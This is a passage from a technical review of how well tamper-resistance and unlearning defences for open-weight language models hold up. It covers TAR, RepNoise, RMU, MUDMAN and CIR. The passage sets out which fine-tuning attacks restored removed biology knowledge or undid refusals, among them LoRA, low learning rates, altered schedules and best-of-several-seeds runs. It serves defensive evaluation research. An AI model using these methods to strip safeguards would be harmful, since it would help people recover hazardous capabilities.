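| Biology | No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | No defence | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | No defence | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
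| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The undefended model scored much lower in chemistry and cybersecurity than in biology, so an attacker has less to recover in those two subjects. A fairer comparison is to divide each defended model's score above chance after the attacks by the undefended model's score above chance. For TAR, the result was 22% in biology, 9% in chemistry and 17% in cybersecurity. For RMU, it was 88%, 92% and 80%.

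Two of the biology attacks used the WMDP benchmark's own forget set, almost 600,000 passages that the defender had not trained on. Both left TAR at 24% but raised RMU to 70% and 71%. TAR's defence therefore extended beyond the text used in training. Hu and colleagues had already recovered removed knowledge with harmless background text, and some attackers here trained only on harmless biology. This raised RMU to 68% at one learning rate but left TAR at 24%.

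The attacker failed to get a model that answers the questions, but these results don't show that the knowledge was gone. A model with a loss of 7 on biology text can barely predict that text, and someone who tries to restore the hazardous knowledge may be damaging the model's ability to handle biology. This still counts as a successful defence under TAR's threat model, but accuracy near 25% here is weaker evidence of removal than the Deeb and Roger test would provide. The main results also give MMLU scores only from before the attacks.

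### What the resistance costs

TAR lowered MMLU accuracy by 12.6 points in the biology experiment, 11.7 in chemistry and 7.5 in cybersecurity, an average of 10.6. RMU lowered it by just over one point on average. Random guessing scores 25%, so the biology model lost about 30% of its accuracy above that level on subjects the defender was trying to preserve.

The average MMLU drop of 10.6 points leaves out subjects related to the removed one, where the damage may be greater. The forget set for biology includes thousands of passages on cell biology, most of which is useful to students and doctors.

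In the earlier version, Tamirisa and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. The biology results are percentages averaged over that version's 28 attacks.

| Version of the method | MMLU before attack | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAR | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 59.4 |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
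| No activation term in the retain loss | 49.6 | 26.6 | 38.7 |

Random Mapping alone lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.6 points, and adding the adversarial training lowered it by another 4.8. Random Mapping also lowers the model's accuracy on hazardous knowledge before an attack, and the adversarial training keeps that accuracy low under attack. Without Random Mapping, the model kept much of its hazardous knowledge, but the attacks didn't increase it. Dropping the activation term reduced both MMLU accuracy and resistance to the attacks.

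The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ controls the trade-off between general capability and tamper resistance. In the conference version, lowering it from 4 to 1 raised MMLU from 54.7% to 62.5%, recovering more than half of the lost accuracy. It also weakened resistance, raising average biology accuracy after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%. Few developers of general-purpose models would accept the full MMLU loss, so the lower weight may be more realistic.

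Ordinary users also need to be able to fine-tune an open-weight model. In the earlier version, 800 steps of training on economics raised the biology-protected model's accuracy on economics questions from 56.7% to 64.2%, with no change in its WMDP score. The cybersecurity-protected model improved from 56.8% to 62.2%, and its WMDP score rose by about one point. Both runs used a learning rate a tenth of the lowest one simulated for biology, so these encouraging results don't show whether harmless fine-tuning also works at the rates TAR was built to resist.

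### The refusal experiment

Tamirisa and colleagues also tried to make refusals survive fine-tuning, a separate problem from removing knowledge. They started from the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse, and ran 100 rounds instead of 750.

The simulated attacker trains for 64 steps on harmful answers from a public set of conversations. The defender uses direct preference optimisation, the method from which NPO derives, because entropy would be a poor loss for a model that has to produce a coherent refusal. Each training pair has a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer to the same request as the rejected one. The defender calculates the loss on the attacked copies. By the end of training, the copies preferred the refusal almost every time, at every stage of the simulated attack.

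The test attacks fine-tuned the model for ten passes through 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. The defender had not trained on these conversations. Tamirisa and colleagues then measured the success rate of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, to measure how much the defence reduced the model's conversational ability.

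| Model | Jailbreak success before tampering | Jailbreak success after tampering | MT-Bench before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

Representation rerouting trains a model so that its activations on harmful requests move away from their original direction. It gave by far the best protection before tampering but the worst afterwards, so resistance to prompts did not predict resistance to fine-tuning.

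After tampering, TAR did 8.6 points better than ordinary refusal training, but almost two-thirds of the jailbreaks still worked. Before tampering, it more than doubled the jailbreak success rate, which affects everyone who deploys the model, not only those who try to alter it. Tamirisa and colleagues say that protection before tampering was not their priority, and suggest combining TAR with a method such as rerouting. The near-perfect results on simulated attacks carried over poorly to new data, unlike in the biology experiment.

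### Attacks that got through

Biology accuracy averaged 35.2% across the 26 attacks, but it was between 24% and 30% after 18 of them and between 43% and 68% after the other eight. The first four rows of the table each cover two variants of the same kind of attack.

| Attack on the biology model | Accuracy with TAR | Accuracy with RMU |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 68%, 62% | 70%, 69% |
| Learning rate ten times lower than the lowest simulated | 60%, 61% | 66%, 67% |
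| Learning rate that repeatedly falls and restarts | 53%, 52% | 65%, 64% |
| A different optimiser, Adadelta | 43%, 44% | 58%, 68% |
| The other 18 attacks | 24–30% | 54–71% |

The average depends on how many variants of each attack the testers included, but an attacker would choose the most effective one. Against LoRA, the protected model scored 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. All the simulated attackers trained every weight, so the model was never trained to resist LoRA. The defence worked better in the other two subjects. Across all 24 attacks, accuracy never exceeded 38% in chemistry or 36% in cybersecurity, though LoRA was among the strongest attacks on both.

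The success of the low learning rate is more surprising. In the two-weight model, a smaller step only slows the attacker down, and a larger one cancels the protection. Against TAR, smaller steps recovered most of the knowledge in the same 500 steps, while larger steps recovered none. TAR must therefore do more than slow the attacker. Its protection seems to depend on the attacker taking steps about as large as those in the simulation, perhaps because steps of that size move the weights into regions where training stalls. The partial success of the falling-and-restarting schedule fits this explanation, since it spends part of its time at low rates.

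Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and conclude that TAR is sensitive to the choice of simulated attackers. They expect that later work could easily fix the weaknesses, citing an experiment in the appendix. An attack that mixed retain-set and forget-set training had broken earlier versions of TAR, so they added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulation. In the paper's earlier version, the addition reduced biology accuracy after a 1,000-step mixed attack from 63.9% to 24.7%. It also helped against other attacks, reducing the average over all 28 from 50.2% to 31.3%.

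It is easier to patch a known weakness than to anticipate a new one. Tamirisa and colleagues added the mixed attack because it had beaten their defence, and they could do so only because they had not yet released the model. They did not add LoRA or a lower learning rate to the biology simulation, so it is unclear whether doing so would work, or how much it would reduce MMLU accuracy. They present tamper resistance as a supplement to other measures, because it raises an attacker's initial costs but does not stop a determined one.

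The claimed durability also fell between versions, from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds. The earlier version reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. By the time the conference version appeared, other researchers had begun testing the method. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), warned against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the same attack on TAR could fail from one random initialisation and succeed from another, a difference that an average over three runs can hide.

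## Independent tests of trained-in resistance, 2024 to 2026

Like most developers of defences, Tamirisa and colleagues chose the attacks used to test their own method, TAR. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google independently tested two defences, using the models their developers had released. One is the biology version of TAR. The other is RepNoise, a 2024 method by Rosati and colleagues that trains a chat model until its activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. RepNoise does not simulate an attacker. Rosati and colleagues had reported that a protected Llama-2 chat model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

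### Rerunning the defenders' own attacks

Qi and colleagues first reran the original attacks with the same settings and code, changing only the order of the training examples. The RepNoise code kept that order fixed, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. With shuffling turned on, they ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an undefended one after the same attack.

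The TAR code shuffled the examples, but a later step may have cancelled the shuffling. Qi and colleagues corrected this and repeated three of TAR's original 1,000-step attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised biology accuracy on WMDP to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, but for each attack, the best of five runs exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's accuracy of about 70%.

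An attacker can keep the best run and discard the others. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. An attack that works 30% of the time will probably fail in a single test, but five runs give the attacker an 83% chance of success.

The results also depended on the training software used for the attacks, which both groups of defenders had written themselves. When Qi and colleagues used a popular public program instead, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and the model defended with RepNoise resisted them no better than the undefended model. They also found mistakes in the RepNoise code, which trained the simulated attacker to predict the questions and the blank filler after each answer, instead of the answers alone. About 75% of the test questions had also appeared in the data used to train the defence and carry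 out the attack.

For TAR, a change to the learning-rate schedule made the attack reliable without noticeably more computation. Qi and colleagues got the idea by plotting the attacker's loss. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradients were very large during the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting updates were large enough to damage the model before it could relearn anything. With smaller steps at the start, most of the jump disappeared and the loss fell smoothly to zero. This fits the earlier finding that TAR resisted large learning rates better than small ones, and suggests that much of the protection came from making the start of the attacker's training unstable.

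Qi and colleagues also used the same schedule to train the TAR model only on harmless biology text from the retain set, and the model regained most of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that training on harmless biology text left accuracy at 24%. Qi and colleagues argue that training on text without the removed information cannot restore it, so the information must have remained in the model. The Deeb and Roger test relies on similar reasoning but has more control over what the new text might teach, whereas general biology could help with some WMDP questions. RepNoise is a clearer case, because training on 100 harmless examples unrelated to the harmful questions largely restored the model's willingness to answer them.

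### Hidden knowledge and lost ability

The first released TAR model failed a simpler test that required no training. It scored about 25% on WMDP biology when testers gave it the questions as plain text and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers identify the answer in its written reply, accuracy rose above 45%. Even in the plain format, adding the marker that normally opens a text raised accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%. The model's apparent forgetting therefore partly depended on how the testers asked the questions. Qi and colleagues went further in the first version of their paper, writing that WMDP accuracy is sometimes uncorrelated with whether a model has truly unlearned the knowledge.

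Tamirisa and colleagues released a corrected model in October 2024, independently of this retest. They had found that the retain set wrongly included many biology passages, so the original training had been preserving some of what it was meant to remove. They asked Qi and colleagues to evaluate the corrected model, and it scored close to 25% in every prompt format, so the correction solved the prompting problem. It did not stop the fine-tuning attacks, as the results above on repeated runs and training schedules all come from the corrected model.

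The correction also made the model worse at answering harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, and it often produced nonsense. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 such questions with GPT-4o's help and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how poorly another language model, GPT-2, predicted the text. Higher values suggest less fluent text. The score was 3.8 for the original Llama 3 model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one.

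The damage extended well beyond biology. The TAR paper had measured this damage mainly with MMLU. Qi and colleagues added tests that require the model to write out its reasoning or a program. They tried two prompt formats and kept the better score for each test.

| Test | No defence | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
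| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Conversation, out of 10 (MT-Bench) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

A developer looking only at MMLU would see a loss of about ten points and miss the drop in the mathematics score, which shows that the model had become nearly useless for some ordinary work. Both TAR models also complied with more harmful requests than the original did (last row). Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training.

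Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claims in the 2025 conference version. In their conclusion, they describe TAR as the first method to prove robust under the red-teaming they considered, and they thank five of the retest's authors for discussions. The qualification about red-teaming matters but doesn't settle the disagreement, because three of the attacks that succeeded in the retest came from the TAR team's own list.

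Qi and colleagues conclude that neither defence can yet protect an open-weight model from someone who adapts the attack to it. They think such defences may still make attacks harder for some attackers, or prevent honest users from removing a safeguard by accident, and they object mainly to broad claims of durability. They draw a comparison with burglary ratings for safes, one of which certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly specify an attacker's tools and time, then test thoroughly within those limits. By that standard, the two successful LoRA attacks matter more than a good average over all 28.

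### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether other methods had the same weakness. The researchers compared eight ways of removing hazardous biology knowledge from the eight-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. They saved eight models at different stages of training for each method and added the corrected TAR release, for a total of 65 models.

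Every model faced 11 attacks. Five used prompts, and most of these searched automatically for effective wording. The other six were tampering attacks. Two altered the model's embeddings or activations while it ran, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on biology papers or unrelated encyclopaedia text. Each attack had to work for any question, so it could not succeed by forcing particular answers.

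Che and colleagues compared the methods before attack with a score that subtracts general damage from successful forgetting:

$$S=\frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-0.25}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one and $W$ is accuracy on WMDP biology. $U$ combines three tests of general ability, with half the weight on MT-Bench because it measures fluency. A score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on the removed subject and has lost no general ability. The table shows the highest-scoring model for each method, with WMDP accuracies as percentages.

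| Method | WMDP before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
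| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 | 0.85 |

Gradient difference balances gradient ascent with a retain term. Latent adversarial training exposes the model to hostile changes in its activations. ELM (erasure of language memory) and PB&J (pullback and project) are other recent unlearning methods.

Against representation rerouting, the best of the five prompt attacks raised accuracy by only two points, while tampering raised it by 40. For every method that had kept the model fluent, the most effective tampering attack restored more than 30 points of accuracy, even though the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

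TAR was the exception. According to the paper's text, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points, although the largest gain in the summary results is eight. But the TAR model had an MT-Bench grade of 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1. Its WMDP accuracy was 42 points below the original model's and its combined general ability was 38 points lower, so little of the forgetting was specific to biology. Che and colleagues therefore regard its resistance as unremarkable. The MT-Bench grade depends heavily on the prompt. Qi and colleagues had measured 5.3 for the corrected release with the beginning-of-text marker and 2.3 without it, both still a clear loss.

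The two tests of TAR are consistent. Sixteen steps is a quarter of the length of the attacks simulated in TAR's training, while the successful runs in the earlier retest lasted up to 1,000 steps. TAR therefore delayed recovery more than the other methods did, but the model had already lost much of its usefulness.

Tampering tests may also be useful for companies that keep their weights private. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the researchers outside the institute could not see. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Testers can thus use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what an unforeseen jailbreak might reveal, at least for models derived from Llama 3, the only family in these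 experiments.

### TamperBench and the search for the worst case

A determined attacker would search for better settings, but a fixed list of attacks leaves out that search. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) included it in *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, and automatically tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. Eight of the attacks were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data to represent accidental damage. The ninth altered the model's internal representations.

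TamperBench measures refusal rather than knowledge removal. Its main score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model's answer to a harmful request is compliant, specific and convincing. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result from each search, but counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search could select a model that agreed to everything but could no longer give useful help. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

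For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 within that limit. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences. The released TAR model did best among these five, with a worst-case harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. Hossain and colleagues attribute 0.08 of that loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

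The loss of ability makes the improvement of 0.12 hard to interpret. The harmfulness score depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is, so a damaged model can score lower without refusing more often. The cap on lost ability is also relative to each model's starting point. For TAR, it excludes any attack that lowers MMLU-Pro by more than 0.018. On the test's 560 questions, a score of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.016, so whether an attack on TAR counts could depend on chance.

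Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences into three models themselves, using the default settings from the original papers. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the chat version of Llama 3, but had no effect on the version without chat training or on Qwen3-8B. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, destroyed most of the Llama models' measured ability, reducing their MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.

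Poor defence settings might explain some of these failures, since the attackers had 40 attempts and the defenders only one. To test this, Hossain and colleagues first weakened a LoRA attack by limiting it to at most 64 steps and making only 2% of its data harmful. They then searched for defence settings that resisted the strongest version of this attack, and afterwards let the attacker search again.

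Tuning helped against the weakened attack. On Qwen3-8B, Booster, a defence meant to reduce the effect of harmful fine-tuning steps, lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07. On the version of Llama 3 without chat training, the score also fell from 0.56, but only to 0.41. A reimplementation of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama 3. In five of six cases, the tuned defences also reduced general ability less than the default ones did. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version still scored at least 0.82.

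The weakened attack resembles a customer uploading data with a few harmful examples to a fine-tuning service. Someone who has downloaded the model has no reason to accept either limit. Tuning could therefore make these defences useful to a company that controls the training process, but the results suggest they are unlikely to protect an open-weight release.

These findings apply only partly to unlearning. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so the attacker needs only to change its behaviour. If a defence had removed the knowledge, the attacker would have to supply it again, which could require much more data. TamperBench could not easily detect that difference, because its main score measures how convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct. A model that had forgotten virology could still score highly by confidently making up answers. Hossain and colleagues say that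 the toolkit can also test methods that leave a model without the knowledge, but they did not focus on these.

The results are more relevant where unlearning only suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, because the attacker's task is then much like overcoming a refusal. Che and colleagues found that models rapidly recovered unlearned knowledge, which suggests that this is often the case. The lessons about searching for settings and measuring lost ability apply to either kind of safeguard.

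### Why the figures differ and what a fair test needs

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples. To Casper and colleagues' knowledge, the best resistance that independent researchers have confirmed is only around several hundred fine-tuning steps.

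Those two figures use different units. Ten thousand examples amount to 156 steps at 64 examples per step, as in many of the attacks on TAR, or 2,500 steps at four per step, as in the RepNoise attacks. Hossain and colleagues, citing a 2025 preprint of Casper and colleagues' paper, give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look more exact than it is. A fair report should include the number of steps, the number of examples per step and the total computation.

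Much of the real gap comes from the choice of attackers. A defender who simulates full fine-tuning at certain learning rates tends to test similar attacks, and even a long list of variations may cover only a small part of what an attacker might do. Casper and colleagues point out that each existing method trains against a narrow class of tampering, and suggest that more varied training might give broader resistance. They also list kinds of tampering researchers have not yet studied adversarially alongside these defences, including merging two models, rounding a model's weights, and training a second model on its outputs.

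*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a related objection. Someone running a model on their own computer may not need to change its weights, since altering the prompt or the internal activations takes far fewer resources. A defence that resists fine-tuning perfectly could still fail against such an attacker, so testers should either include these attacks or state that the claimed protection excludes them.

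The effort spent on each side also affects the result. A defender has usually spent months tuning the defence and may try only a few settings for each attack. Testers such as Hossain and colleagues create the opposite imbalance when they search 40 attack settings against a defence with default settings. A fair comparison would let the defender tune first, then freeze the model and let the attacker search, as in the weakened-attack experiment. The attack should also be designed around how the defence works. After one look at TAR's loss curves, Qi and colleagues found a schedule that hundreds of random trials might have missed.

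Repeated runs are essential because chance can make either the attack or the defence look better. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result for the defender across several random seeds, the numbers that control the order of the data and other chance elements. A defence will tend to look weaker after 200 runs than after five, so a paper should report how many runs it used and preferably the whole range of outcomes. Testing the most successful attack on new questions would also show whether it had merely exploited noise in the original test.

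A model that has lost capability can look safe, both before and after an attack. Testers should compare the defended model with the original on tasks that require long answers, including harmless questions close to the removed subject, and repeat the tests after the attack to see whether the attacker ended up with anything useful. If they set a limit on lost ability, measuring the loss from the original model would show whether the attacked model is still worth using, while measuring it from the defended model shows only the damage done by the attack. Both comparisons are useful when the defence has already done as much damage as TAR.

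An attacker can stop fine-tuning when the model is most useful to them, and testing only at the start and end of the attack can miss that point. *TamperTest*, a framework presented in 2026, therefore measures a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning. It summarises the run in one figure, the tamper resistance integral, which makes it easy to compare models and rank defences. But a model whose safeguards fail briefly before it collapses could still score fairly well, even though an attacker could have saved a copy while the safeguards were down.

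Even an accurate count of the fine-tuning steps a defence withstands doesn't show whether it would deter anyone. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether getting suitable training data would be a serious obstacle. Most developers of leading open-weight models do not publish the results of any tampering tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

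## MUDMAN and the question of what meta-learning adds, 2025 to 2026

The retests of TAR did not establish how much its simulated attacks had contributed, since a badly damaged model also resists fine-tuning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the components of such methods to find which ones make forgetting last. Their method, MUDMAN (meta-unlearning with disruption masking and normalisation), simplifies TAR's meta-learning and adds a mask that blocks weight changes likely to harm retained abilities. Earlier methods let unlearning damage the model and relied on training with the retain set to repair it. Sondej and colleagues think such repairs take a lot of computation, because the original training had already brought the weights close to their best values.

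### One round of MUDMAN

MUDMAN keeps two sets of weights, the main model $\theta$ and a copy $\phi$ that plays the attacker. Each round has four steps:

1. The main model trains on a batch of retain-set text. Its update follows $m$, a running average of the retain gradients, which represents the retain set better than any single batch.
2. The copy takes one ordinary training step on forget-set text, as an attacker would.
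3. The defender computes the gradient of the forget loss at the copy's weights and divides it by its own length, giving $g=\nabla\ell_f(\phi)/\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\phi)\rVert$.
4. The defender sets to zero every entry of $g$ whose sign differs from the matching entry of $m$, and applies the rest to the main model.

With $\alpha$ as the step size and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the last step is

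$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,g\odot\mathbf{1}[\operatorname{sign}(g)=\operatorname{sign}(m)]$$

After a set number of rounds, the defender replaces the copy with a fresh one. The defender uses the copy's gradient to update the main model, which is the first-order approximation again. TAR runs a 64-step attack before each update, whereas MUDMAN updates the main model after every step the copy takes. Sondej and colleagues found in early experiments that this interleaving worked better.

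Four invented weights show what the mask does. The unlearning gradient in the second column has length 10, and the step size is 0.01.

| Weight | Unlearning gradient | After normalising | Retain average $m$ | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |

For small steps, multiplying each update by its entry in $m$ and adding the results gives the change in the retain loss. Here the loss falls by 0.0023, but without the mask it would rise by 0.0015. The mask slows forgetting, however, because the two blocked weights had large unlearning gradients, so the masked update achieves only 26% of the expected reduction in the forget loss. The protection depends on how well $m$ represents everything the model should keep.

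Without normalisation, forgetting would almost stop as training goes on, because the unlearning gradients shrink. In one test on the smallest model, the loss on the forget set after relearning was 8.5 with normalisation and 4.8 without it.

MUDMAN trains only one weight matrix in each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block that researchers believe stores much of a language model's factual knowledge. This matrix determines which of the MLP's neurons are active. Changing other parts of the model tended to harm general performance more for the same amount of forgetting.

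### The dormant-circuit hypothesis

Researchers had used MAML for unlearning without explaining why it helped, and Sondej and colleagues propose a mechanism. A circuit is a group of weights that together perform some function. Ordinary unlearning may switch a harmful circuit off before erasing it. The circuit then has no effect on the output, so its weights receive almost no gradient and further unlearning can't erase them, but an attacker can still switch the circuit back on. Training the copy on the forget set switches the circuit back on during unlearning, so the defender can continue to erase it.

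The two-weight model from earlier behaves this way. While $w=0$, ordinary unlearning gets no gradient for $p$ and leaves it at 1. After three attack steps, the copy has $w=0.875$. The derivative at that point is $(pw-1)w\approx-0.109$, so a defender who takes the gradient from the copy reduces $p$.

Sondej and colleagues did not trace circuits during unlearning, so it is unknown whether large language models behave like this. One of their side experiments is consistent with the idea, though. They computed the unlearning gradient once, on the original model, and reused it throughout instead of training a copy. This worked about as well as meta-learning at first but then fell behind, which they attribute to the stored gradient becoming outdated.

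Their reason for training the neuron-switching matrices fits less well with the hypothesis that attackers recover knowledge by reactivating dormant circuits. They suggest that once a neuron is inactive, training can't change its incoming or outgoing weights, so an attacker can't relearn through it. Both claims could be true if the attack reactivates a neuron indirectly, by changing the layers that feed it, but the experiments do not test this.

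### What hundreds of search trials showed

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on Pythia-14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. One task was to remove the ability to predict Python code, a harmless skill that gives a clear signal for comparing methods. They stripped comments from the code so that the models would not unlearn English as well. The other task was to remove knowledge of molecular biology. They used only the Llama model for this task because the other two did not score above chance on WMDP even before unlearning.

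For each method and each ablated version, an automated search tried 300 to 800 combinations of settings. Each trial unlearned the material and then applied the same relearning attack. The search aimed to find the settings that left the model worst at the task after the attack, and it rejected trials that did too much damage to the model's other abilities. In the WMDP experiment, the limit was a drop of one percentage point on MMLU, excluding questions on biology and health.

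Masking made by far the largest difference and accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR. Sondej and colleagues put that advantage at 40%, but only in their abstract, which does not say what measure the figure refers to. Meta-learning and normalisation clearly helped on WMDP. On the other tests, which measured loss on Python and biology text, both tended to help, but not for every model. Removing one of them sometimes gave slightly better results, though the difference was never significant. The ablations therefore do not fully support the paper's conclusion that each component significantly improves robustness across models and datasets.

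Meta-learning did not improve unlearning of a third target, a tendency to give cruel answers about animals. Sondej and colleagues call this puzzling and suggest that such tendencies may be shallower than knowledge or skills. Training several copies instead of one did not help when the total computation stayed the same. The researchers also tried to block relearning directly by shrinking the gradients an attacker would follow, much as a small $p$ does in the two-weight model, but these attempts did worse than ordinary gradient-based unlearning.

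Sondej and colleagues compared MUDMAN with their own single-loop version of TAR, not the released method. Their version left out Random Mapping, the initial safeguard that much of TAR's resistance depended on. The 40% figure therefore compares MUDMAN with TAR's meta-learning core, with much less training than TAR normally uses.

The attack was also narrow. It used plain gradient descent at one learning rate for each task and lasted roughly 60 to 150 steps, and the defender tuned every setting against it. Sondej and colleagues tried LoRA attacks but dropped them because the results varied too much, probably because some starting points were lucky. Dropping them makes sense for comparing defences, but a real attacker would keep the lucky runs. LoRA and a change of learning rate defeated TAR. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the Deeb and Roger test, which would help show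 whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

### Selective updates without an attacker

Three months later, two of the same researchers, Sondej and Yang, published *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). Their method has no simulated attacker. It keeps MUDMAN's normalisation and its aim of avoiding damage, but replaces the mask.

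They start from the observation that unlearning one fact disturbs others that merely resemble it. When they computed the update for forgetting that Paris is the capital of France, it overlapped by 84% with the update for forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The structure of a weight update explains why. If a layer receives activations $a$ and the loss has gradient $g$ with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weight matrix at that token is the product $ga^\top$. For two facts, the overlap is

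$$\cos\big(g_1a_1^\top,\,g_2a_2^\top\big)=\cos(g_1,g_2)\,\cos(a_1,a_2)$$

Sentences about capitals produce similar activations and gradients, so their updates are similar too. Most of the update therefore affects what the sentences share, such as the idea of a capital city, and little of it is specific to France.

The product also shows why MUDMAN's mask fails to block some of the harm to other facts. That harm runs along whole rows and columns of the matrix, but its exact pattern within them varies from fact to fact, so a mask built from one set of facts misses many of the individual weights that matter for another. In an example based on capital cities, Sondej and Yang got a harm-to-forgetting ratio of 33% when they masked individual weights and 5% when they masked whole rows and columns.

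CIR finds the directions in which activations and gradients vary most across the forget set and removes those directions from both before multiplying them to form the update. The remaining components should be specific to the facts the developer wants to remove.

The strongest evidence for selective updates comes from 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Sondej and Yang recorded each run's WMDP accuracy when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack usually reversed the forgetting that came after this point but did not raise accuracy above the recorded level, so the forgetting that lasted was the part that had caused almost no damage. A possible reason is that an attacker's training text uses the same general concepts that careless unlearning breaks, so training on it repairs them. Sondej and Yang chose 0.1% by trial and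 error as the highest threshold at which the pattern held, so it may not apply to other models or attacks.

They report that CIR reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology, and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because the competing methods, representation rerouting and gradient difference, achieved almost no lasting reduction. Neither simulates relearning, so the comparison does not show whether CIR is better than MUDMAN or TAR.

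### Dominant and minor components

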